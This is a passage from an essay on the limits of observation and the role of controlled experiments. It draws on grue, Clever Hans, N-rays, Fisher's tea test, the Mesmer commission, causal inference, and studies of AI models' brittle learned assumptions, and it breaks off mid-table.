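The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about ordinary language in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the second implies that emeralds dug up in 2051 will be blue.

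Whether "grue" or "green" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, depends on which words a person learned first. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's answer was that people should keep using the words that have served them in past predictions. This describes what people do but hardly proves that they are right. No experiment before 2050 can separate the two hypotheses.

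### Machines with the wrong assumptions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a problem of this kind to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999.

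The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained it a little further on examples of the forces, had it predict the rest, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a simpler program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

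The test may seem unfair because a planet's mass makes almost no difference to its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model could not have learned the mass by watching. To address this, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion depends on both masses. The formula from that model had the force shrinking exponentially with distance, which is still wrong.

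The model predicted the positions of planets well, as Kepler did without a law of force. But the rules it had learned worked only for the task it was trained on, and its success at that task did not reveal this limit. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover his law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also looks to inductive biases for an explanation, noting that even 20 billion tokens (units of data) had not been enough for the force law to emerge.

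Strong expectations can also override visible evidence. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had one normal picture and one with the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears, and the models had to count that part. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the normal number. The normal pictures serve as a control, but high scores on them alone would look like an ability to count. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

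People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which makes the comparison a little too favorable to them. Most of the models were also fairly small, and the main test ran them without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on for four of them raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised it by 4.3 points.

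Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had found the same pattern in five leading models of that year. All five were perfect on the unaltered pictures. On altered ones they counted correctly 17% of the time on average, and on pictures of three-legged birds about 1%. As the models reasoned at greater length, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. The models may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, so the fall may not mean that too much reasoning lowers accuracy.

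These errors come from the models' assumptions, not from the channel, because the extra ear is visible in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activity contained part of the information needed to count it, and that the models made these errors less often when their attention to the right region was strengthened. A better reasoner could therefore avoid this kind of mistake with the data it already has, without an experiment.

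### Whether data correct bad assumptions

There is a general reason to expect data to wear down a bad assumption. Suppose two people want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. One expects 90% and the other 10%, and each is about as confident as someone who has already seen ten tosses. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, Bayes' rule gives them the estimates

$$\frac{9+h}{10+n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1+h}{10+n}$$

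The gap between them after *n* tosses is 8/(10 + *n*), however the coin lands. It starts at 80 percentage points and falls to 0.8 after 990 tosses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general version in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If two observers agree about which events are impossible, and both update by Bayes' rule on the same data, then with probability 1 their predictions about all future events will eventually be nearly the same. The theorem puts no limit on how much data this takes, and if an observer's prior is strong enough, it can take more than anyone could collect.

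Seriès and Seitz describe a study in which people watched faint moving lines on five consecutive days. At first, their tendency to assume slow motion biased the direction they saw. Nobody corrected them, but those who practiced with lines moving twice as fast gradually lost the bias and then developed the opposite one.

Convergence fails if an observer gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Someone who is completely certain that the coin is fair will still be certain after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, and will put the result down to luck. Evidence can still change people's assumption about lighting, because the priors estimated in *Where is the light?* are above zero in every direction.

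A more common problem is that nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. Bayes' rule weighs the hypotheses on a list, but it has no step for adding one. The physicists who timed the neutrinos had a list of possible errors that didn't include a loose connector. Running an experiment doesn't solve either problem by itself. A person who rules a hypothesis out completely will explain away an experimental result as easily as any other evidence. But experiments can produce results so surprising that people look for new hypotheses.

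Convergence also fails if two hypotheses predict the same data, which is why the angina surgeons' records could not settle whether tying the arteries worked. If one observer is 90% sure that the shaded disk is a bump lit from above, and another is 90% sure that it is a dimple lit from below, a million photographs of it from the same spot will not change either observer's confidence. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds, because the observers agree about what the next photograph will look like and disagree only about what is in front of the camera.

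An intervention helps here, since either observer could shine a lamp on the disk from a known side and see which edge lights up. A more important case of the same difficulty arises when different causal models fit the same observations. But an experiment can distinguish between hypotheses only when they predict different results for it, and the "green" and "grue" hypotheses don't.

### Whether the assumptions are mostly true

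A defender of pure reasoning could accept all this and still argue that the assumptions that survive evolution and training may be mostly true. Evolution has tested animals' assumptions for hundreds of millions of years, and training tests machines' assumptions against enormous amounts of data. Animals whose assumptions were badly wrong would have died out, and machines with such assumptions would have scored badly and been replaced.

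Seriès and Seitz report that when people are unsure how a line is tilted, their judgments are biased toward horizontal and vertical. Measurements of edges in photographs show that horizontal and vertical ones are more common, to about the degree that people's judgments imply. Expectations about motion also seem to suit the part of the eye involved. When people move forward, the scene at the edge of their vision streams outward, and in that region they are biased toward seeing outward motion, strongly enough that an object drifting inward at 7 degrees per second can appear to stand still.

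This is good evidence about edges and motion, which animals have always had to deal with. It is much weaker evidence about questions that didn't affect our ancestors' survival, such as how much angina patients improve after a sham operation.

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, goes further and denies that evolution favors true perceptions at all. In his interface theory, perceptions are like the icons on a computer desktop. A blue icon in the corner of the screen helps the user open a file, but the file itself is neither blue nor in the corner.

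To illustrate the argument, suppose an animal needs salt, and too little is as bad as too much. It finds amounts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are worth 1, 5, 5 and 1 to it. It can see only two colors. If it sees 1 and 2 as red and 3 and 4 as green, the colors track the true amount, but each color is worth 3 on average, so seeing them doesn't help it choose. If it sees 1 and 4 as red and 2 and 3 as green, it can choose green every time and get 5. An animal with the second kind of color vision will outbreed one with the first, although it can't tell from the colors which amounts are larger.

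Hoffman and colleagues generalized this in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They proved that if an animal has *n* possible perceptions and all ways of assigning payoffs are equally likely, the strategy that tracks payoff beats the one that tracks truth with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is about 98% for 100 perceptions.

Critics object to counting every assignment of payoffs equally, an assumption that also weakens the no-free-lunch theorem as a guide to real life. They add that an animal uses the same eyes for many purposes. Suppose the animal in the example sometimes needs as much salt as it can get, so that the four amounts are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The colors that served it well before are now useless, because each color stands for a pair of amounts, either 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, and both pairs average 2.5. An animal that could see the actual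 amount would do well at both tasks. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations with changing goals, and accurate perception won. Another objection is that Hoffman learned about evolution by looking at the world, and so relies on perceptions the theory discredits. Hoffman replies that the proof uses only the abstract logic of selection, but people had to observe real animals to find out whether that logic applies to them.

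The board game Othello is a test case where the truth is known. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict the next move from game records and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The models often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. As Hoffman would expect, the models had retained what their training rewarded and were less accurate about the rest. But they also got much of the board right, as the critics would expect, because it is hard to work out the legal moves without a roughly correct board.

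## What controls do and what they leave undecided

A distorted channel or a false assumption can go undetected no matter how much we observe. According to step 4 of the argument, controlled experiments can expose the resulting errors, but whether they do depends on the controls. Experimenters have five main controls, and each catches a different mistake.

| Device | What the experimenter does | Error it catches |
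|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Follows similar cases that go without the factor under study | Crediting the factor with a change that would have happened anyway |
| Negative control | Runs the procedure with the supposed cause absent, so that no effect should appear | A false signal that comes from the procedure |
| Positive control | Runs the procedure where an effect is sure to appear | A test too weak to detect anything |
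| Blinding | Hides from the people involved which case is which | Expectations that change what people feel, do or report |
| Randomization | Lets chance decide which cases get which treatment | Differences between the cases that existed beforehand |

A single group can be both a comparison group and a negative control, as the patients who received only an incision were in the angina trial. Patients who stayed at home would have been only a comparison group, because they would have shown how many people recover without help but not how many feel better after any operation.

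A positive control matters most when an experiment finds nothing. If a laboratory finds no virus in a patient's blood, it has to know that its test would have found the virus in a sample that contained it.

### A test with eight cups of tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained randomization with an imagined experiment in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), a chapter first published in 1935. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter makes eight cups, four each way, and gives them to her in random order. She knows that there are four of each kind and has to sort them.

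If she can't taste the difference, she is guessing. She could pick out her first cup in 8 ways, the next in 7, then 6, then 5, which makes 1,680 sequences. Each set of four cups turns up in 24 different orders, so the number of different sets is

$$\frac{8\times 7\times 6\times 5}{4\times 3\times 2\times 1}=\frac{1680}{24}=70$$

Only one of the 70 possible choices is right, so a guesser gets a perfect score 1.4% of the time. Getting three of the four right would not be good evidence. Sixteen of the choices have exactly three right and one has all four, so a guesser does at least that well 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time.

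A bigger test leaves room for mistakes. With twelve cups, six of each kind, there are 924 possible choices. In 37 of them, or 4%, the guesser gets at most one cup of each kind wrong. That is just under the 5% that experimenters usually allow.

These figures assume that a guesser can rely only on luck. Suppose the experimenter put sugar in every milk-first cup and in none of the others. The lady could then sort the cups by sweetness and would only have to guess which group was which, so her chance of a perfect score would be 35 in 70. A careful experimenter would leave out the sugar, but cups also differ in thickness, temperature and strength of tea, and Fisher held that nobody could ever list all such differences.

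Randomization makes it unnecessary to list every difference between the cups. If the thickness, temperature and strength of the eight cups completely determine which four the lady picks, and chance alone decides which four get the milk first, she has exactly 1 chance in 70 of being right, because every set of four is equally likely. This holds however large the differences are and whether or not anyone has noticed them.

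Drawing lots would not have separated the effects of the milk from those of the sugar, because the two were given together. When something always accompanies a treatment, its effects will look like effects of the treatment. In the angina operation, the effects of the incision could be mistaken for those of the treatment in the same way.

Fisher also recognized that failing the test would not prove the lady had no ability. One perfect score is not enough to prove that she has some, since a person who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of getting one. He regarded an effect as demonstrated only when experimenters know how to run a test that will rarely fail to show it.

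### Mesmerism

In the 1780s many Parisians believed that Franz Mesmer, a physician from Vienna, could cure them with an invisible fluid. He called it animal magnetism and taught that every illness came from a disturbance in its flow. Patients sat around a covered wooden tub and pressed iron rods from its lid against their bodies where they hurt. Some felt nothing, while others coughed, wept or fell into convulsions, a few of which lasted more than three hours. Mesmer's followers called these fits "crises" and thought they helped the cure.

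Donaldson (2014), in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, translates the main documents of the affair, including Mesmer's 1780 proposal for a trial. The Paris medical faculty would treat twelve patients in the ordinary way and Mesmer would treat another twelve, with the patients divided by lot. The faculty refused. Mesmer's plan had a comparison group and randomization, but no blinding. If his patients had done better, it might have been because of their hopes, or because ordinary eighteenth-century medicine harmed the others.

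In 1784 Louis XVI appointed commissioners, including Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to investigate Mesmer's method. Mesmer would not let anyone examine it, so his follower Charles Deslon demonstrated it. Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge it by its cures. They declined, because many sick people recover without treatment. They described a young woman with swollen glands in her breast whose surgeon had recommended a patent remedy, Le Peintre's water. The swelling disappeared after a violent coughing fit at the opera, and they remarked that if she had been taking the water, Le Peintre would have got the credit.

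The commissioners looked at immediate effects instead and tried to separate the effects of the fluid from those of the patient's imagination. Deslon said that a sensitive person would react to a tree he had magnetized. He chose a boy of about twelve he knew to be sensitive, and magnetized one apricot tree in Franklin's garden while the boy waited indoors. The commissioners then led the boy, blindfolded, to four other trees, and he got worse as he moved away from the magnetized one. At the first tree, 27 feet from the apricot, he sweated and coughed. At the second and third he grew dizzy and his head ached more. At the fourth, 48 feet away, he lost consciousness and his limbs went stiff.

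This result was harder to dismiss than a failure to react would have been. The commissioners pointed out that if the boy had felt nothing even at the right tree, Deslon could have said that the boy was not sensitive enough that day.

They tested a linen worker, Mademoiselle de B**, more completely. Once they told her that Deslon was magnetizing her from behind a closed door when he was not. Later they seated her against a doorway covered with paper, which the fluid could supposedly pass through, and a commissioner secretly magnetized her from the other side while she chatted. He then came into the room and magnetized her openly.

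| | She believed someone was magnetizing her | She did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone was** | Convulsions within 12 minutes | No effect in 30 minutes |
| **Nobody was** | Convulsions within 3 minutes | Her ordinary state |

The effect depended on what she believed, not on whether she was magnetized. On its own, the half hour behind the paper would have been weak evidence, since she might have been less sensitive that day. The commissioners foresaw this objection, so they magnetized her openly straight afterward as a positive control.

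They concluded that the fluid did not exist. They did not test whether Deslon's patients recovered, and they based their further claim that the convulsions were harmful on medical reasoning, not experiments. Deslon accepted that imagination caused most of the effects and suggested that doctors should use it, which their experiments could neither support nor refute.

The commissioners, who included some of the best scientists of their time, admitted that they could have made the same mistake as everyone else if they had seen only the public sessions.

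### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He seemed to add, read, tell the date and pick out wrong notes in a chord. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, charged no fee and sincerely believed that the horse could think. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager who understood horse training, watched for tricks and found none. They also ruled out accidental signals of any familiar kind.

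Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then tested Hans and reported the results in *Clever Hans*, a book first published in German in 1907. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer.

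Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so the tests with a questioner who knew the answer worked as positive controls. A tired or nervous horse would have failed both kinds of test.

The next task was to find out how Hans was getting the answers. With large blinders on, he was right 6% of the time when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in more than a third of those tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. He got 72% of these uncertain tests right. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

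Pfungst eventually noticed that after asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. To check this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Hans even began tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

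So Hans had a real ability, though not the one people credited him with. He could detect movements that a circus manager had missed.

### N-rays

In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after Nancy, the city where he worked. He detected the rays by eye in a dark room, where they were supposed to make a small spark or a faintly glowing screen a little brighter. More than a hundred scientists published about them over the next few years. Some of them reported that the human body gave off N-rays, while other scientists looked for the rays and saw nothing.

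Robert Wood, an American physicist, visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in *The n-Rays*, a letter to *Nature*. Wood could see no change in brightness, so he asked the observers to say when he was blocking the rays with his hand. Their answers bore no relation to his hand's movements.

Blondlot's group also used an aluminum prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, and measured the positions of its lines to about a tenth of a millimeter. During one of these measurements, Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on finding the lines in the same places. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, one of the few materials that supposedly gave off no N-rays, and the clock face stayed just as easy to see.

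Wood's substitutions combined a negative control with blinding. If he had only reported that he saw nothing, a believer could have blamed his eyes. But the French observers reported seeing the effect when its supposed cause was missing, so poor eyesight or a badly adjusted apparatus could not explain the result. Most physicists outside France soon lost interest, although Blondlot never accepted that he was wrong.

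### A puzzle test for AI models

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues that people who test AI models should look for hidden causes of success, as Pfungst did. She made this argument in a 2025 lecture, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. One of her examples is ConceptARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles, each about a simple concept such as "inside" or "horizontal". The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

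Mitchell's group gave the puzzles to people and to three leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the grid was right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the models' remaining cases, the rule was either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 ignored orientation and got the right grid by luck.

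A model's account of its own rule may be unreliable, but here the stated rule nearly always matched the grid the model produced. The models had received each grid as text, with a number for each color, and some of their rules depended on those numbers, which people never saw. When the researchers gave the models pictures instead, the models did badly. Yet they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to draw the grid, for instance because they had misjudged its size, so a score can be too low as well as too high.

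An earlier experiment from the same group is closer to Wood's missing prism. GPT-3 had done about as well as people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis tried similar puzzles with made-up alphabets, which had some letters in a different order or used symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as before. GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did much worse, which suggests that the models' success had depended partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

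### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned the idea behind these cases into a general requirement, which she sets out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A result supports a claim only if two things are true:

- The result fits the claim.
- The test would very probably have given a result that fits less well if the claim were false.

Mayo calls a test severe if it meets the second condition. A lady who cannot taste the difference will fail Fisher's test 69 times in 70, so a perfect score is good evidence. If there is sugar in the milk-first cups, she will fail only half the time, and a perfect score is very weak evidence. A horse that could not read would still have answered correctly in Hans's public performances as long as the questioner knew the answer, so those performances did not test whether Hans could read.

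A controlled experiment is not always a severe test. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that people only thought. To test this, he predicted that Hans would fail when he held a placard in front of his own mouth or covered the horse's ears, and would succeed when he left a path for the sound. Pfungst reports that 47 of the 48 trials came out as predicted. But von Osten knew what to expect each time, and his head movements were giving Hans signals. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans got some answers right with his ears covered, and he did as well when Pfungst did not think the question.

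The severity of a test is also hard to judge, because an observer has to estimate how often the claim would pass if it were false. That estimate can rest on a false assumption, like the invented surgeon's guess that only 30% of patients would improve without the tying. Von Osten could have calculated that 47 successes out of 48 were almost impossible if Hans was not hearing him. Randomization is especially useful here because it can provide the estimate. In Fisher's test, the figure of 1 in 70 comes from how the experimenter shuffles the cups and doesn't depend on a theory of how people taste tea.

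### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist can never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction *O* from a hypothesis *H*, the physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>, about the instruments and the conditions:

$$(H\ \text{and}\ A_1\ \text{and}\ \dots\ \text{and}\ A_n)\ \Rightarrow\ O$$

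If *O* does not happen, at least one item in the bracket is false, but one cannot tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he held that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by making large enough changes to other beliefs.

Deslon did this in Franklin's garden when the boy collapsed at the wrong tree. He suggested that all trees are naturally magnetic and that his own presence had strengthened their magnetism. He kept his belief in the fluid and gave up the assumption that ordinary trees carry too little of it to matter.

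Whether this is reasonable depends on what a person believed beforehand. To see how, suppose that the boy cannot collapse at an ordinary tree if the fluid exists and such trees carry none of it, and that in all other cases he is equally likely to collapse. Two observers are both 95% sure that ordinary trees carry none, and they treat this as independent of whether the fluid exists. They disagree about the fluid. Bayes' rule then gives these invented figures:

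| | Fluid exists, before | Fluid exists, after | Ordinary trees carry none, before | Ordinary trees carry none, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded commissioner | 50% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| Convinced magnetizer | 99% | 83% | 95% | 16% |

The commissioner stops believing in the fluid, while the magnetizer keeps that belief and drops the assumption about the trees. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, so one experiment can leave two careful people disagreeing more about the auxiliary assumption than they did before.

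People can answer Duhem by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. The commissioners told Deslon that if all trees were magnetic, sensitive people would have convulsions whenever they went into a garden. As for Deslon's presence, the boy had sat opposite him in the coach on the way there without any trouble. Donaldson's documents show no new experiment on this point. Ordinary experience was enough, so passive observation helped settle what the experiment had left open.

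This does not refute Quine. Deslon could have said that the boy was immune in coaches. But each excuse implies further predictions, and having to keep adding excuses is a disadvantage that the rival explanation avoids. Duhem thought that physicists would eventually recognize an untenable position by good sense, even though logic does not require them to.

### Recognizing a good instrument

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described a related problem in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had used large aluminum bars to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whose detector worked without knowing whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress.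 He argued that in practice scientists judge an instrument to be good when it gives the result they think is right, and that they settle such disputes partly by social means, such as reputation and persuasion.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had other evidence about the detectors. As a positive control, Weber's critics put energy pulses of known size into their bars and confirmed that the bars registered them. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, and that his own method of analysis would detect them better. Some critics then analyzed their data by his method and still found no waves.

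Weber's group also ran a negative control by accident. They reported that their signals coincided with signals from a detector in another laboratory, but they had misread the time zone. The recordings that seemed to match were about four hours apart, so their method could find coincidences where there were none.

Collins is right that each of these checks relies on some assumption. No one could prove that a test pulse resembled a real wave without having seen one. But the reasoning is circular only if the disputed result is the sole evidence that the instrument works, and that is rare. Wood's check worked whether or not N-rays existed. Removing the prism should have moved the lines if the rays were real, and there should have been no lines if they were not, so an observer who kept finding the same lines was not measuring N-rays.

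Physicists have since built this kind of check into the search for gravitational waves. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO project, which uses lasers to look for these waves, secretly put a fake signal into the data. Their colleagues found it, analyzed it for months and prepared a paper before learning it was a test. When LIGO detected real waves in 2015, its members already had evidence that they could recognize one, although that evidence depended on a theory of what a wave should look like.

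### Whether results carry over

A controlled experiment can be right about the cases it covers and misleading about others. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright make this point in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). A randomized trial estimates the average effect of a treatment on the people in the trial. Whether the treatment will work elsewhere depends on what they call support factors, the other conditions it needs to have its effect.

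Cartwright uses class size as an example. In the 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young pupils to small or ordinary classes, and the pupils in small classes did better. In 1996, California reduced class sizes statewide. It needed thousands of extra teachers at once, hired many who were not fully qualified, and turned other rooms into classrooms. Evaluators found little improvement that they could attribute to the smaller classes.

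Suppose, with invented figures, that a small class raises test scores by 10 points if the teacher is well trained and has no effect otherwise. If a share *p* of teachers is well trained, the average effect is

$$\text{average effect}=10\,p$$

A trial in a state where 80% of teachers are well trained will find that a policy adds 8 points. In a state where only 30% are well trained, the same policy will add 3. The trial's result was correct, but it doesn't show that the policy's effect depends on teacher training.

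Experimenters can answer part of this by varying the support factor itself, for instance by comparing small classes under trained and untrained teachers. They still need to know how many trained teachers the second state has, which takes a count rather than an experiment. They also have to assume that the factors they haven't tested make no difference. Avoiding experiments doesn't solve the problem, since records from Tennessee would be no better a guide to California than an experiment there.

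### Errors that nobody has thought of

The same fallible observer who made the mistakes also designs the controls. It seems that an experimenter will not include a control for an error they have not thought of.

Mitchell recounts an example from 2007, when researchers showed babies a puppet play in which a round shape struggled to climb a hill. One shape helped it up and another pushed it down. Afterward almost all the babies reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. They had run controls, including one for a simple preference for upward motion.

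The first team's controls were good for the errors it had in mind, but in 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill when it succeeded. They varied when the climber bounced, and the babies chose whichever shape appeared with the bouncing. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly. A member of the original team answered in 2015 that the new puppet shows differed from the originals in ways that might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

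However, an experimenter does not always have to anticipate the exact error. Before the experiments, Stumpf expected that any accidental signals to Hans would be faint whispers through the nose. He could not believe that a horse would notice movements that people missed. He was wrong, but the tests in which nobody knew the answer still worked. Because nobody could give Hans the answer, these tests would have exposed his reliance on a whisper, a nod, a smell or anything else that depended on a person who knew.

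This kind of control can also fail if someone else present knows the answer. Hans once gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates when the questioner did not know the answers. Pfungst found that the horse's keeper had been standing nearby and knew those four. Hans failed completely with dates further off, whose weekdays the keeper could not work out either.

Randomization also helps in part, because it deals with differences between the cases that nobody has listed. But the bounce in the infants' puppet show, like the sugar, came with the treatment, so assigning babies to shows at random would not have revealed it. For such errors, a rival who wants to prove the experimenter wrong may be more useful than any formal method. The second group looked for a flaw in the puppet show because it doubted the conclusion.

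### Whether experiments suffice

So the claim in step 4 that experiments are sufficient is true only in a weak sense. A well-designed experiment can expose an error if the error would change the outcome of some comparison the observer can make. But the observer may not think of that experiment, and there are questions no intervention can answer. A careful experiment can even make a false result more convincing, as the neutrino team's second one did.

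Intelligence matters more than the argument may suggest. A better reasoner would think of more possible errors, notice the bounce sooner and choose controls that cover whole classes of mistakes. But it could still have learned whether Hans could read the cards only by hiding them from the questioner or finding a case where someone else had. Bacon's hope for a method that would make all minds nearly equal looks mistaken, since von Osten and Pfungst both ran experiments on the same horse and got opposite answers.

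An observer also has to accept the result. When Hans first failed with the blinders on, von Osten became furious with the horse, and Stumpf thought von Osten would finally change his mind. By the next day, von Osten believed in Hans as firmly as ever. After Stumpf told him the full results, he wrote to forbid any more experiments, saying their purpose had been to confirm his theories.

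## What can be learned by watching and what requires intervening

According to step 3 of the argument, collecting more of the same data or thinking harder about them cannot expose every error. Hospital figures from the first year of COVID-19 are an example. Doctors disagreed about steroids, which suppress the immune system and so might either protect the lungs or help the virus. *A systematic review of corticosteroid treatment for noncritically ill patients with COVID-19* includes a study by Wu and colleagues of 1,514 severe cases. Of the 531 patients who received steroids, 83 (15.6%) died in hospital, compared with 26 (2.6%) of the 983 who did not. On these figures, patients on steroids were six times as likely to die.

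RECOVERY, a large British trial, randomly assigned COVID-19 patients to get the steroid dexamethasone or not. Among patients on oxygen but not on a ventilator, 23.3% of the 1,279 who got the drug died within 28 days, compared with 26.2% of the 2,604 who did not. Over the whole trial, 22.9% died with the drug and 25.7% without it, according to *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*. The benefit depends on the patient and the dose. Patients who needed no oxygen did slightly worse on dexamethasone, though that could be due to chance. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that higher doses harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not on breathing support.

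The two studies covered different patients, so comparing them doesn't show exactly what went wrong in the raw figures. The most likely explanation is that doctors gave steroids to the patients they were most worried about. The gap in Wu's study was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. A drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

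| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 135 of 450 died (30%) | 20 of 50 died (40%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 50 died (2%) | 18 of 450 died (4%) |
| All patients | 136 of 500 died (27.2%) | 38 of 500 died (7.6%) |

The drug helps both kinds of patient, yet the bottom row makes it look deadly. Severity is a confounder, because it makes both treatment and death more likely. If the files don't record severity, an analyst has only the bottom row, and adding a million more patients wouldn't change the percentages.

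### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses two expressions that look alike and mean different things. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happens to be true. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone steps in and makes x true in every case. In the invented hospital,

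$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{drug})=27.2\%,\qquad P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{drug}))=\tfrac12(30\%)+\tfrac12(2\%)=16\%$$

Without the drug, the two figures are 7.6% and 22%. So patients who got the drug died more often than those who did not, but giving it to everyone would save six lives per hundred patients.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with dice. Someone rolls two dice and announces only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is zero. But if the announcer intervenes by announcing a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is zero stays at one in six. The announced sum is then uninformative because the dice no longer determine it.

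Pearl arranges questions about causes in three levels:

1. *Seeing.* What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
2. *Doing.* If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
3. *Imagining.* My headache has gone. Was it the aspirin that stopped it?

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system by a *structural causal model*, a list of rules that set each variable according to its direct causes and some unobserved influences. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. A full model answers every question at all three levels, and the answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every model, the complete set of answers at one level does not determine all the answers at the next level up.

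"Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board. Exceptions do exist. If a lamp always does exactly what its switch does, experiments on the switch settle every question about what would have happened. But all the exceptions are between doing and imagining. Whatever the true model is, some other model fits all the same passive data but gives a different effect for an intervention, so the part of the theorem about seeing and doing does not depend on the true model being drawn at random.

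One of their examples makes this easier to believe. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Gets the drug? | Would recover without it? | Would recover with it? |
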